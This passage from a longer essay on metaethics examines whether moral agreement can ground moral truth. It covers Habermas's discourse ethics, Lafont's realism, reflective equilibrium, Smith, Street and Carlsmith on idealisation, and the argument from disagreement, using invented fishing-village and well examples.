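To apply (U), the villagers suppose everyone follows the first proposal. The fish return and Tomas loses nothing, but Ines can't cover her costs and four people lose their jobs. Ruth could live on 100 kg, but the fish are dead by the time she has weighed them, so the rule would make her waste them. Ines and Ruth can both explain their objections in terms the others understand, and the proposal fails.

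The villagers then consider a limit of 40 kg per person, with any surplus going to a common kitchen. This meets both objections, but Tomas would lose a third of his catch. He suggests exempting people who fish alone and limiting the other boats to 37 kg per person, arguing that he did the least to cause the shortage. Ines replies that her crew need to eat as much as he does, so everyone should have the same limit.

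Each reason is sensible, and one side may persuade the other. If not, (U) gives them no way to choose between the rules. Both would save the fish and let everyone cover their costs, so all three people could accept either. If we add the 1983 clause about alternatives and let people judge by their own catch, neither rule passes, because Tomas prefers a different rule from the other two. They could vote or split the difference, but Habermas would call that a compromise rather than moral agreement.

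Consensus could also fail over the facts, if some villagers blamed warmer water for the decline and expected a limit to achieve nothing. It could fail over values too. If Ruth's family believed that any limit insults the god who provides the fish, no amendment would satisfy them. Habermas distinguishes moral questions, about what is equally in everyone's interest, from ethical questions, about what makes a good life for a person or a community. He expects universal agreement only on moral questions, and would probably treat Ruth's belief as an answer to an ethical one. But Ruth thinks that the god's will binds everyone, so treating her belief as a view about her own way of life already rejects part of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Seyla Benhabib, Thomas McCarthy and Hilary Putnam among the critics who argue that Habermas cannot keep the two kinds of question apart. (U)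 itself requires the participants to consider one another's values.

### Deriving (U) from argument

Habermas does not want to defend (U) by appealing to moral feelings, because a moral sceptic may not share them. He begins with something that the sceptic does too, which is to argue. The derivation has four steps:

1. People who argue seriously are trying to convince others by reasons. They therefore assume that the conditions of the ideal speech situation hold, at least well enough for the argument to be a real test.
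2. They cannot consistently deny these assumptions. Someone who says "It is raining but I don't believe it" commits a performative contradiction, because what he asserts conflicts with what he does by asserting it. A man who says that he convinced his neighbours by threatening to burn their boats is in similar trouble. He did not convince them. He silenced them.
3. To justify a norm is to show the people concerned that it deserves their acceptance, which is the idea that (D) expresses. Moral norms bind people in general and affect what each of them can have and how each can live.
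4. If all those concerned take part on equal terms, only reasons that give equal weight to everyone's interests and values can decide whether they accept a norm. If nobody lies or threatens, nothing except reasons can. The norms that pass are those whose consequences for each person everyone could jointly accept, as (U) requires.

Apel thought the second step was enough to prove a minimal ethics. Habermas used it only to identify what people presuppose when they argue, and he denied that any moral norm follows directly from the rules of argument. He gives the same answer to critics who accuse him of circularity. According to Habermas, the equal right to speak is a right within the argument and not yet a moral right. The villagers must let Tomas speak if they want to test their reasons, but it does not follow that he has an equal right to the fish.

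### The gap and how defenders fill it

This reply answers the charge of circularity, but Habermas still has much to show before he can derive moral norms from rules of argument. A landowner could let all his tenants speak, answer their objections honestly and then argue that the interests of nobles count for more, all without breaking a rule of argument. The tenants could refuse to accept his view, but their refusal matters only if a norm needs the acceptance of everyone it binds, and the landowner denies that it does. The man who demands a son for a son can deny it too, since he thinks his rule comes from his ancestors and holds whether or not the victim's family agree. Habermas's argument therefore depends mostly on the third step, which gives each person something close to a veto.

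According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, none of the critics accepts the logic of the derivation, and William Rehg may be the only follower who does. Logi Gunnarsson argues that all of Habermas's attempts to derive (U) from such modest premises fail. The libertarian Hans-Hermann Hoppe, once a student of Habermas, also started from the idea that people who argue commit themselves to certain norms, but he concluded that these norms were rights of self-ownership and private property. Since the two men started from much the same idea, their different conclusions must depend largely on their other premises.

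One way to fill the gap is to state the missing premises openly. Benhabib considers (U) redundant and supports (D) with two moral principles, universal respect and egalitarian reciprocity. The landowner's argument then fails, because he does not treat his tenants as equals. But the theory no longer offers any argument to someone who rejects equality from the start.

Others, including Konrad Ott and James Gordon Finlayson, add premises from Habermas's account of how modern societies developed. Habermas came to present (U) as a hypothesis, and he tells a story to make it plausible. In it, members of a society that has lost its shared religion still have conflicts, which they want to resolve without force or mere compromise. They look for a common idea of the good life but don't find one. All they still share is the practice of arguing, which Habermas assumes exists in every culture and has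 no substitute. They therefore have to start from that practice to justify their norms to one another.

This is a good argument for people in that position, and the three fishing families might well accept it. It won't persuade the man of honour, who still has his tradition and sees no need to replace it. Habermas also wanted to answer the suspicion that (U) merely expresses European values by deriving it from universal features of argument. But if the derivation depends on a history of modernisation, people who distrust that history will distrust (U) as well. Amy Allen makes this criticism. She thinks Habermas treats European modernity as the outcome of a learning process, and so as more advanced than other ways of life.

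### Truth and rightness

On one reading of his early work, Habermas explained both truth and moral rightness as what everyone would agree on in an ideal discussion. This account of truth was close to Peirce's. Habermas later gave it up because people can justify a belief as well as anyone could and still be wrong. In *Verdad y justificación*, the Spanish edition of his 1999 book *Truth and Justification*, he distinguishes testing a belief in discussion, where only reasons count, from testing it in action, where people find out whether they can get by in the world if they rely on it. The fishing families may agree, after a faultless discussion, that 320 kg a day is safe, and the fish may still disappear. Whether a statement is true therefore depends on the world, not on agreement, however well justified.

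Habermas thinks moral rightness differs from truth because norms belong to the social world, which consists of relationships between people and depends on what they believe and do. A valid norm is one that deserves acceptance, and a norm deserves acceptance if everyone concerned would accept it under ideal conditions. No further fact could make their agreement mistaken. In *Communicative Ethics* Habermas says justified agreement only indicates that a statement is true, but makes a "constructive contribution" to the validity of a norm.

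On this view, actual agreement can be mistaken. The families may have overlooked someone, such as the people who fish the next bay, and may have to reconsider after hearing from them. Only the agreement that an ideal discussion would produce cannot be wrong. Habermas also denies that the participants can make anything they like right, because they do not choose the moral point of view, the structure of argument that requires them to hear everyone and answer with reasons. He is an anti-realist on the stricter definition, since he thinks rightness consists in what people would accept. But he thinks valid norms are objective in a weaker sense, because they hold for everyone and a moral question has a single right answer.

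Strydom (2018), in *On Habermas's differentiation of rightness from truth*, questions whether truth and rightness can be separated in this way. He asks in his subtitle whether a concept of achievement can do without a concept of validity. For example, if "right" refers only to what a discussion could achieve, it is unclear what the families are trying to get right while they are still discussing the catch limit.

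### Lafont's objection

The philosopher Cristina Lafont develops this worry into an argument for realism in *Realismo y constructivismo en la Teoría moral kantiana* (2002). She agrees with Habermas about truth but thinks his account of rightness undermines his claim that there is moral knowledge. Moral discussion makes sense as a search for knowledge only if there is something to know. When people argue about whether a norm is just, they assume that it either is or is not. They don't say that it used to be just and no longer is.

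In Lafont's view, the participants are looking for norms that serve generalisable interests, which no human being could rationally give up. A norm is just if it protects these interests equally for everyone. She accepts that the existence of such interests is an empirical question. If there were none, we would no longer understand what it meant to call a norm just or unjust. But anyone who joins a moral discussion has to suppose that there are some, just as anyone who argues about the fish stock has to suppose that there is a bay with fish in it. Her realism adds no strange moral objects to the world, because everyone already agrees that people have interests, and the dispute is about whether all of us share any of them.

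She then asks what it could mean for rightness to consist in ideal acceptability, and finds a problem with each answer:

- If whatever the participants agree on is right *because* they agree on it, morality rests on a collective decision. Lafont cites Ernst Tugendhat, who argued that such an agreement is an act of will, and that the real issue is then who shares in the power to decide. Once they have decided, nobody can say that they got it wrong.
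- If ideal participants would agree *only* on norms that really are in everyone's interest, (U) is true but empty, because the ideal already includes being right. The participants would need to know everything about the norm's consequences and about human interests. And people who could not be wrong would have no need to discuss anything.

Lafont recommends reading (U) more modestly, as a test that limited people can apply with the information they have. A norm that passes is justified for now. Habermas himself wrote that such a norm is indexed to the time and the knowledge available. But whether a norm is just does not depend on either, so in her view a norm that passes may still turn out to be unjust, just as a well-supported belief may turn out to be false.

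The catch limit shows why this is persuasive. The families accept 40 kg per person because they expect the fish to recover and everyone to be able to earn a living. If an undetected disease is killing the fish and the limit's only effect is to ruin Ruth, the norm was never equally in everyone's interest, even if everyone agreed to it and nobody was deceived or silenced. Habermas could reply that an ideal discussion would have included information about the disease. But then rightness depends on a fact about the fish that the villagers could not discover by talking to one another.

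Habermas rejects the realist reading because he thinks a norm, unlike a statement about fish, has no validity beyond being worthy of acceptance. Lafont quotes him as saying a norm's ideal justification does not refer to anything that exists beyond the discussion. Habermas's remark that participants must be willing to revise how they see themselves gives this view some support, because not all interests are fixed before the discussion begins. Ines may think at first that she needs a large boat, then realise after hearing from Tomas that she needs a secure income instead. If the discussion helps to form such interests, the participants cannot simply be reporting on them.

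Lafont replies that some interests do not change in this way. When a norm seems to harm people's basic interests, we look for a different norm because we cannot realistically change the interests. Ines can learn to want a smaller boat, but not to do without food. Habermas also has difficulty explaining why a moral question should have only one right answer. In a passage Lafont cites, he traces this to a "decision" to treat rightness as analogous to truth, then warns that the word is misleading. Lafont objects that he offers no other explanation.

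Her argument is strongest for norms that protect needs everyone has. It is weaker for the choice between the last two catch limits, which both protect everybody's livelihood. Generalisable interests may not determine which of them is fairer. In cases like that, Habermas can plausibly say that a fair agreement settles a question that was open until then. But he wants agreement to do this for all moral norms, and a norm that lets people starve seems wrong before anyone has discussed it.

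### Reasons and results

Habermas and the pragmatists both judge norms by their effects on people. For Habermas, the participants in a discourse compare the consequences they can foresee before adopting a norm, so they can reject a disastrous one without first living under it. Pragmatists want to see the results, since forecasts are often wrong. The two methods work well together. After a season under the catch limit, Ines would know whether she could pay her crew, and she could report this in the next discussion. Habermas gives action a similar role in correcting beliefs about the world, but not in correcting norms, although (U) makes a norm's validity depend on its consequences.

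Another difference is that Misak's argument requires Caligula only to treat his victims' experience as evidence, whereas (D) requires him to convince them. (D) also requires more than any real discussion can achieve. A norm may affect people who are in a coma or not yet born, and others have to speak for them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that two people imagining what everyone else would say are hardly better placed than one person doing the same, so much of the advantage over Kant disappears. Its earlier edition concludes that for many norms the best we can have is a partial justification, meaning that the arguments for the norm do not convince everyone, but nobody has conclusively defeated them in discussion with reasonable people.

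Pragmatists treat agreement as at most evidence that a norm works, whereas Habermas treats actual agreement as evidence of what people would accept under ideal conditions, and holds that this ideal acceptance makes the norm valid. Christopher McMahon argues that this becomes incoherent if it means that nobody can judge a norm until everyone has judged it together. Tomas would have no reason to vote for a catch limit, since whether the limit was valid would not be settled until after the vote. And if Ines later withdrew her agreement and fished as she pleased, the norm would lapse and nobody could criticise her for breaking it. Habermas can avoid the second problem by insisting that only ideal agreement counts, but then the villagers need a way to tell what they would ideally agree on. Experiments on deliberating groups can show only how real discussion affects people's views.

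A pragmatist would look first at who has enough water from the thirty households' well, while Habermas would ask whether anyone had been afraid to object. The pragmatist could miss the fear in a village with plenty of water, and Habermas could miss that a village had misjudged the well despite discussing it freely. Agreement also does not ensure that people will act on it, and Habermas concedes that being convinced by moral reasons is a weak motive. Ines might sincerely accept the catch limit and still land an extra crate at night, whereas people who have kept to a rule for years at least have habit to help them follow it.

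## Coherence and idealised reflection as routes to agreement

Pragmatists test a norm by living under it, and Habermas wants people to defend it to one another. A person can also examine her moral views on her own, by asking whether they fit together. Coherentists hold that this fit justifies them. Some philosophers go further and define what is right, or what a person has reason to do, by the views she would hold after perfect reflection. In both cases, people will agree only if reflection leads them to the same views.

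### Reflective equilibrium

The American philosopher Nelson Goodman described the procedure as it applies to logic in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). We justify a rule of inference by showing that it permits the inferences we accept, and an inference by showing that it follows the rules. When a rule and an inference clash, we change whichever we are less willing to keep. Goodman admitted that this is circular but thought the circle a virtuous one.

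John Rawls applied the idea to morality in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and called the result reflective equilibrium. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* treats as standard, a person proceeds like this:

1. She collects her considered judgements, some about particular cases and some more general. These are judgements she made when she was reasonably well informed, was not frightened or upset, and stood to gain nothing. Rawls also leaves out any that she has little confidence in.
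2. She looks for principles that would explain these judgements and extend them to new cases.
3. Where a principle conflicts with a judgement, she revises one of them.
4. She considers rival principles, arguments for and against them, and relevant theories from other subjects, such as psychology and economics. She then revises again.
5. She stops when her principles and judgements agree.

A person who only tidies up her initial judgements reaches a narrow equilibrium. Rawls and Norman Daniels, who did much to develop the method, recommend the wide equilibrium that comes from the fourth step. That step can change her mind completely, for example if she reads Marx or Nietzsche and decides that most of her old convictions were mistakes. Nobody could consider every principle and argument, though, and Rawls himself compared his theory of justice with only a few rivals.

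Daniels added a condition to stop people from counting the same judgement twice in support of a principle. Suppose a villager thinks that lazy people should get as much water as everyone else, and defends this by claiming that nobody chooses to be lazy. If she believes the claim only because letting a lazy man go short would be unfair, the claim gives her principle no new support. The claim would add support if she had learned it from research on how people form habits.

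### Justified or true

Coherentists about justification start from a regress. If one belief justifies another, something must justify the first, and so on for ever. Foundationalists stop the regress with beliefs that need no support from other beliefs. Coherentists say that beliefs can support one another, so a moral belief is justified by its place in a coherent system of beliefs.

David Brink defends coherentism about justification in *Moral Realism and the Foundations of Ethics* (1989). On his account, the beliefs that must cohere include beliefs about which of our moral beliefs are reliable, for example that we judge a quarrel better when we are not part of it. Brink is a moral realist who treats coherence as evidence of moral truth, so a coherent set of moral beliefs could still be false. Sayre-McCord defends coherentism about justification too.

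A coherence theory of moral truth is a much bolder claim. W. V. Quine suggested it when he contrasted ethics with science. Scientists can check their theories against observation, and he thought that moral philosophers, who have no such check, must settle for coherence as their account of truth. Dale Dorsey (2006) set out how such an account could work in *A Coherence Theory of Truth in Ethics*. If the theory is correct, there are no moral facts beyond the right set of beliefs, so that set cannot be mistaken. But a defender of the theory has to specify which set is the right one, and this is difficult when people who reflect equally well reach different conclusions.

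### Two villagers with the same beliefs

Nadia and Emil live in the village with the shared well. They agree on one principle and on three judgements about cases, but they are not equally confident of them. The numbers in this invented example show how much weight each person gives each belief.

| | Nadia | Emil |
|---|---|---|
| Principle: only need should affect anyone's share of water | 5 | 5 |
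| A sick woman should get extra | 3 | 3 |
| A man who refuses to help repair the well should get less | 2 | 4 |
| A woman who dug the new shaft alone should get extra | 2 | 4 |

The principle fits the judgement about the sick woman but conflicts with the other two, because neither refusing to work nor digging a shaft changes how much water a person needs. Both villagers revise their beliefs by the same rule, keeping the compatible set with the greatest total weight and giving up the rest.

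They have two sets to choose from. One contains the principle and the judgement about the sick woman, and weighs 8 for both of them. The other contains all three judgements without the principle, and weighs 7 for Nadia and 11 for Emil. So Nadia keeps the principle and decides that the idle man and the digger should get ordinary shares. Emil replaces the principle with one that fits all his judgements, which is that need and work should both affect shares.

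Neither Emil nor Nadia has misapplied the rule, and neither holds conflicting beliefs. Comparing how coherent their systems are may not settle the matter. Emil kept three of his four beliefs and Nadia only two, but Nadia's system is simpler because shares depend on a single factor. Choosing between them requires deciding how much simplicity matters compared with keeping the judgements we began with, and people can disagree about that too.

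This is only a small problem for the claim that coherence justifies moral beliefs. Nadia and Emil may both be justified, even though at least one of them is mistaken if there is a fact about the idle man's share. It is a bigger problem for the claim that coherence makes moral beliefs true. If each person's own system determines what is true, "the idle man should get less" is true for Emil and false for Nadia, which is relativism. A theorist could instead count as true only what appears in every coherent system the villagers could reach. Then it would be true that the sick woman should get extra, but there would be no truth about the idle man's share, which is what the villagers are arguing about.

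T. M. Scanlon, a leading defender of the method, would tell them to look for where their views diverged. They might find that Emil has repaired walls all his life while Nadia spent years nursing her mother, and each might then trust some of their own judgements less. If they check everything and are still content with both systems, Scanlon thinks the result is pluralism rather than relativism, because the judgement that two views are equally well justified can itself be objective. That seems right, but it means careful reflection need not produce agreement.

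One person can also reach different conclusions at different times. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a study by Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman (2015), who found that the order and wording of cases affected professional philosophers' judgements, and that neither reflection nor expertise reduced the effect. If the order in which Emil thinks about the cases changes his weights, it may also change his principle. A defender can reply that Emil should learn about such effects and correct for them, since a wide equilibrium takes psychological theories into account. But Emil could learn that the order influenced him and still not know which order to trust.

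### Bad starting points

Nadia and Emil both began with decent opinions. In *Is Reflective Equilibrium Enough?* (2010), Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath consider someone who is confident that morality requires killing people at random. This belief can be a considered judgement in Rawls's sense, because the person who holds it may be calm and well informed and have nothing to gain. If he gives it enough weight, he will revise his other beliefs to fit it, and the more thoroughly he does so, the more coherent his system becomes. Richard Brandt had earlier made the general point that a person's strong initial belief in something is no reason to think it credible, and that if none of the starting beliefs is credible, making them consistent may produce only a consistent fiction.

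Defenders of reflective equilibrium mostly reject excluding unjustified judgements from the start, because the procedure is partly meant to determine which moral judgements are unjustified. Knight argues in *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* that we have little choice but to rely on human judgement somewhere, since nobody can derive moral principles from morally neutral facts.

Another reply appeals to Rawls's conditions, under which people cannot use the method while they are frightened. Anyone who thinks we ought to use the method therefore has some reason to reject a code that would keep everybody in terror. This excludes some cruel codes but not all of them, since a killer whose code called for one secret murder a year would leave nearly everyone calm enough to reflect.

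The encyclopedia entry also compares the killer to a scientist so committed to creationism that he reaches absurd results while apparently following scientific procedure. We don't blame scientific method for those results. But other scientists can show the creationist fossils and radioactive rocks, and he has to explain each of them away. The killer only has to account for his other moral judgements, and he can give those up, so if he is wrong, it is hard to see what would show it to him.

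### Michael Smith's fully rational agents

Real people who reflect may still be ignorant or confused, so the philosopher Michael Smith asks what they would want if they were neither. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), he argues that an act is right if all fully rational agents would want it done in the circumstances. Such agents have no false beliefs, know everything relevant and deliberate correctly. Correct deliberation includes revising one's desires into a unified whole, a process Smith models on reflective equilibrium.

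The standard is what a person's fully rational self would want the actual person to do. A fully rational Emil could argue calmly with the idle man, but the real Emil has a temper, so his rational self might want him to stay at home.

Smith wanted to explain why moral judgements seem to state facts but also tend to move us to act. If Emil believes that, if he were fully rational, he would want himself to share his water, but he has no desire to share it, his attitudes do not fit together. He can make them fit by coming to want to share. Smith considers himself a realist, but his theory is anti-realist on the stricter definition of realism.

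The theory requires all fully rational agents to want the same thing, so if a fully rational Nadia and a fully rational Emil wanted different shares for the idle man, neither share would be right. Smith accepts that there are no moral facts if rational agents would not converge, but he expects that they would. He says that when we argue about what there is reason to do, we treat it as one question with one answer, not one whose answer varies with each person's desires. He also points out that moral argument has often brought people to agree, as it did about slavery. Where disagreement persists, he suspects that people are deferring to authority or have not reflected properly.

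How we argue shows what we presuppose, but our presuppositions may be false. The record of past agreement is better evidence, but only about people like us. Those who came to agree about slavery were humans with similar needs, and many of them shared a religion or a body of law. Smith's claim covers every fully rational agent, however strange its initial desires. David Sobel's *Do the Desires of Rational Agents Converge?* (1999) argues that Smith gives no good reason to expect such agents to agree. Unifying desires is much like what Nadia and Emil did with their beliefs, and people who start with different desires may unify them in different ways.

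Full information may help less than it seems to. In an earlier paper on well-being, Sobel (1994) doubts that one person could fully appreciate every life she might lead. Someone who has lived in a great city can no longer know what it is like to live in a small religious community unaware of any alternative. If she tries the lives in turn, each may change how she responds to the next.

Smith could say that anyone who ended up wanting random killings would not be fully rational. But if he rules out such desires because they are wrong, his definition of rightness already relies on an idea of what is right. Lafont raised a similar problem for Habermas's ideal participants. To avoid this circularity, Smith has to show that someone with these desires makes a mistake we can identify without assuming that killing is wrong.

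### Street's constructivism and the coherent Caligula

The American philosopher Sharon Street holds that what an agent has reason to do follows from that agent's own values, together with the facts. Her view does not require agents to converge on the same values. Schwartz and Velasco (2018), in *Towards a semantics for metanormative constructivism*, describe its core idea as being that our practical commitments make normative claims true. They try to turn Street's informal account of what follows from a practical point of view into an exact meaning for "ought".

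On this view, people can still make many mistakes about their reasons and values. If Nadia wants the well repaired before winter and it can be repaired only with stone from the quarry, she has a reason to fetch stone, even if she has persuaded herself that it can wait. She can also be mistaken in valuing something, if the rest of what she values counts against it. But no standard outside her values determines whether they are correct as a whole. Street rejects standards that are independent of all valuing, partly because of an argument about how evolution shaped our values.

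Street accepts that, on this view, an ideally coherent Caligula would have most reason to torture people. This Caligula, an example she takes from Allan Gibbard, is an emperor who wants only to make others suffer, knows all the facts, and has no conflicting values. Street adds that the rest of us have excellent reasons to stop him, given what *we* value, and that he should not be confused with a real emperor. Real people, even cruel ones, care about many things, and their cruelty may conflict with some of them. A creature with no other concern would be so unlike us that our intuitions about him may not be reliable.

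That is a fair warning, but it makes the wrongness of real cruelty depend on the psychology of cruel people. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith recalls someone with a view like Street's who thought that the Nazis were acting against their own deeper values, because they really wanted security. Carlsmith asks whether our condemnation of them depends on this being true. Even if it is, he thinks, pointing it out is a kind of advice. A bystander who shouts "Stop!" at men beating a beggar is not advising them on how to get what they want. But Carlsmith doubts that objective values would by themselves explain the bystander's authority. If pleasure were the one objective good, we could tell the men that they were failing to maximise it, but this would also be advice.

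It is also unclear how much coherence requires. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about pain in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to pain he will feel on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony next Tuesday to avoid a mild ache on Wednesday. Street defends the possibility that he is making no mistake. In one version of the case, his preferences change at midnight, so on Tuesday he bitterly regrets the choice. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) repeats Street's observation that his earlier and later selves are then effectively at war, with the earlier ones plotting to make the Tuesday self suffer. His values may fit together perfectly at each moment, so whether he has made a mistake depends on whether they must also fit together over time, and he may have no view about that.

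Ordinary people raise the opposite difficulty from Caligula, because our values conflict. Nadia and Emil held the same four beliefs before they reflected, but those beliefs contradict one another, so nothing definite follows from them. To say what each has reason to do, Street has to use their weights, or some other feature of their outlooks, to decide which beliefs to keep. Real people's weights are rarely as definite as the numbers in the table.

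### Choosing an idealisation

Carlsmith raises this difficulty for every theory on which a person's values are whatever an idealised version of her would value. He is sympathetic to such theories, but worries that the many ways of idealising someone may give different results.

Suppose you think of yourself as an altruist and learn that reading a certain novel would turn you into an egoist, even though it contains no false statements or bad arguments. If your idealised self has read it, egoism is right for you, and otherwise it may not be. Your present self would call the change brainwashing, but after reading the novel you would say it had helped you see more clearly. When someone changes your mind about arithmetic, we can check whether you now get the sums right. We can't check a change in your values this way, because on these theories there is no fact about your values apart from what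 the right idealisation would produce.

David Enoch made a related point in *Why Idealize?* (2005). We trust a person with a good watch and good eyesight to tell the time because a good watch and good eyesight help people get the time right. A realist can likewise say that calm and full information help people get right what is valuable. Someone who thinks the idealised judgement *makes* something valuable needs another reason for preferring calm to excitement.

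If we choose the idealisation without consulting the person, full information seems the most neutral option. It corrects some mistakes, such as drinking petrol because you think it is gin, but a being who knew everything would hardly resemble the person it came from. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, whose favourite world is full of intricate machines reflecting light in patterns that he cannot understand. He wonders whether he would be wrong to prefer a world of happy puppies. Knowing all the facts also doesn't settle conflicts of value. Nadia could learn everything about the well and the idle man and still not know how much his laziness should count.

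One could instead let the person choose how to be idealised. But she may be as undecided about this as about everything else, and if her present choice is final, she can no longer ask whether she chose badly. Letting her idealised self choose is no better, because we first need to know which idealised self to ask. Almost any process, including brainwashing, could produce a person who approves of it.

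Carlsmith grants that all reasonable idealisations may converge. Even if they do not, they may overlap. Hardly any plausible version of him would want to spend its life eating bricks, so he can be fairly confident that doing so would be a mistake. Where his possible selves disagree, he thinks he should treat them as advisers and decide for himself. Many of us do use imagined better selves this way. But if a person still has to choose after hearing the advisers, the advisers cannot also be the standard that makes the choice correct.

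### Results that everyone can see

Quine thought ethics lacked the check that observation gives science. Pragmatists reply that people who live under a norm together can observe its effects. Suppose the village adopts Nadia's rule and gives the idle man a full share. By autumn half the men have stopped helping with repairs, the wall has fallen in, and there is less water for everyone, including the sick woman. Nadia believes there is less water because her bucket came up from the well half empty, not because the belief makes her system neater.

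A coherentist about justification can welcome such evidence. Nadia adds it to her beliefs with some credibility of its own, and has to adjust the rest to fit. Suppose it raises the weight she gives to cutting the idle man's share from 2 to 4. Her three case judgements now weigh 9 together, against 8 for the principle and the judgement about the sick woman, so she gives up the principle. She and Emil had the same evidence, and it has led her to agree with him.

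However, what happened at the well does not require her to add two points. She could keep her principle and conclude that the village should pay a mason, or she could support a smaller share for the idle man only to keep the wall standing, without thinking he deserves less. If the men had kept repairing the wall, Emil could still have called it unfair that the idle man drank as much as they did, and no measurement of the water would have proved him wrong. Rydenfelt's reply to Arras, that scientists also rely on background assumptions, applies here, but it does not settle how much the result matters morally, which is what Nadia and Emil disagree about.

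Living under a rule can also change the weights directly. After a summer of carrying stones past the idle man's door, Nadia may become more certain that he should get less. She may have learned what the rule requires of those who work, which she could not have fully understood beforehand, or she may be tired and angry, in which case Rawls would disregard her judgement. We face the same uncertainty about the novel that produces egoists, but Nadia can check her judgement against those of neighbours who carried the same stones.

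Nadia and Emil can agree on a rule without agreeing about all this. Rawls later hoped for an "overlapping consensus", in which people with different moral outlooks support the same political principles, each for their own reasons. Nadia can vote to reduce the idle man's share because she wants the wall repaired, and Emil because he thinks the man has earned less. Their neighbours would see no disagreement until the man fell ill and could no longer work. Both would then give him extra water for his illness, but Emil might still want to take some away for the years he did nothing.

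Some philosophers involve other people earlier. For a study of social disadvantage, Jonathan Wolff and Avner de Shalit interviewed disadvantaged people and those who provided services to them, and revised their theory in response. This is a good way to find out about burdens that a philosopher would overlook, but someone still has to decide how much weight each reply deserves.

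## Moral realism and what agreement would show

Nadia and Emil never settle how far the idle man's lazy years should count against him. A moral realist can say that one of them is right anyway. But if there are moral facts, we would expect people to find at least some of them and come to agree. The ancient argument from disagreement is based on how often they fail to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) quotes the sceptic Sextus Empiricus, who noted that one person thinks bad what another thinks good, and concluded that nothing is good or bad by nature.

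That does not follow, since one of the two people may be wrong. More recent philosophers have usually asked instead whether realists or anti-realists can better explain why people disagree.

### The argument from disagreement

J. L. Mackie gave the best-known version of this argument in *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977). Enoch (2008), in *How is Moral Disagreement a Problem for Realism?*, sets it out like this:

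1. Moral disagreement is deep and widespread, both between cultures and periods and within them.
2. The best explanation is that people's moral opinions reflect their cultures and ways of life, and do not reflect an independent moral reality with varying success.
3. So moral opinions do not reflect such a reality.

People's moral convictions seemed to Mackie to follow from the way they live, not the other way round. An anti-realist would expect this, because if villages invent their rules, different villages will have different ones. A realist has to explain why so many people have missed the truth.

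Realism could still be true if this conclusion is right, because there might be moral facts that nobody's opinions reflect. Enoch, a realist, thinks this would be little comfort, since nobody would then know any moral facts. Realists have mostly attacked the second premise by offering other explanations of the disagreement.

People who seem to disagree about morality often disagree about something else. Two people who both want to save as many lives as possible may argue over which of two switches to press because each thinks a different switch will save more. Societies that treat their dead differently may have different beliefs about what happens after death. People may also be applying the same principle in different circumstances. Two villages may both think that nobody should go thirsty but have different rules about water because one has a deeper well.

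This explains some moral disagreement, but Enoch agrees with Mackie that it cannot explain all of it. He finds it very unlikely that a Nazi would have come to support human rights after learning about the physiology of pain. The doctoral dissertation *The Argument From Moral Disagreement* (2023) also rejects C. D. Meyers's suggestion that the people in well-documented moral disputes share the same values.

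Self-interest explains more of the disagreement. The philosophers Peter Singer and Peter Unger argue that we ought to give almost all our money to relieve famine. If they are right, nearly everyone is mistaken, but the mistake is easy to understand because anyone who admitted it would have to give up either most of their belongings or their good opinion of themselves. Enoch also says it would have been surprising if the American South had condemned slavery while the North defended it. He thinks self-interest also explains why people disagree less about mathematics, where they seldom have much to lose. People do disagree about scientific questions that affect their interests or religion, as evolution does for creationists.

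This is a good defence of realism, but as Enoch recognises, it isn't evidence that realism is true. If people had invented morality to suit themselves, their moral opinions would match their interests just as well. Some people also hold moral views that do them great harm. The man who demands a son for a son, for example, may lose his other sons in the feud that follows.

Realists also point out that people disagree about subjects in which there clearly are truths. An anti-realist can reply that physicists who disagree about a theory usually agree on which experiment would settle it, whereas people who disagree about morality often have no agreed method. Enoch accepts that there is no such method in ethics. But he doubts that physics is so different, since some creationists reject scientific method, and physicists agree partly because we don't count such people as physicists. Philosophers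 also have no agreed method for deciding whether moral realism is true, but anti-realists do not usually conclude that there is no truth about that.

### Disagreement with no visible mistake

John Doris and Alexandra Plakias (2008) argue that some moral disagreements would remain even if both sides had the facts right, reasoned well and set their own interests aside. One of their main examples is the honour culture, in which people expect a man to answer an insult with force. They rely on work by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen. According to *What Should Realists Say About Honor Cultures?* (2014), Nisbett and Cohen speculate that honour norms are a socially adaptive form of deterrence. A herdsman who lives far from any police is less likely to lose his sheep if everyone knows he will fight.

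A realist might say that herdsmen and townspeople share a principle, for example that people may use as much force as their safety requires, and differ only in their circumstances. But a herdsman who defends his honour usually thinks the insult deserves a blow, not only that the blow will protect his sheep. If he still thinks so after moving to a town with a good police force, his circumstances no longer explain why he and his neighbours disagree.

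Doris and Plakias would say that neither the man of honour nor his neighbours need have made a mistake. Enoch questions how anyone could know this. He imagines two people, Joan and John, who do the same long calculation and get different results. Neither seems tired or careless, but we conclude that at least one of them has made a mistake, because we already believe that the calculation has only one correct result. A moral realist can likewise conclude that either the man of honour or his neighbours have made a mistake, even if she can't say how. Someone who calls both sides faultless because neither has made a *factual* mistake assumes that moral mistakes do not count.

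So a realist can consistently keep her view, but it is less clear that she is as justified as we are about Joan and John. We could have them redo the calculation with pebbles, and our belief that sums have one result has survived countless checks of this kind. A realist needs some comparable reason to believe there is a fact about what insults deserve. Enoch accepts that apparently faultless disagreement counts somewhat against realism for someone who is still undecided.

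A realist could also concede that some moral questions have no answer. Perhaps neither of the last two catch limits in the fishing village is fairer than the other. But Enoch warns against using this reply too often. If there is no fact about whether abortion is permissible, people who are sure either way are wrong, so the realist has more mistakes to explain. And if most disputed questions had no answer, there would be few moral truths left to defend.

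### From agreement to truth

People make mistakes so easily that agreement may be more surprising than disagreement. Some realists argue that people come to agree about a subject because they gradually discover truths about it. This is plausible for the boiling point of water. People with different hopes and theories all measured roughly the same temperature, which would be hard to explain if water did not boil at that temperature.

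The English philosopher Bernard Williams denied that this argument works for ethics. In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), he held that if scientists converged on an answer, the best explanation could be that the answer represents how things are. People might converge on ethical views too, but he thought it would be a mistake to explain their agreement in the same way. They might agree because they have similar needs, for example, or because they all live under the influence of one powerful country.

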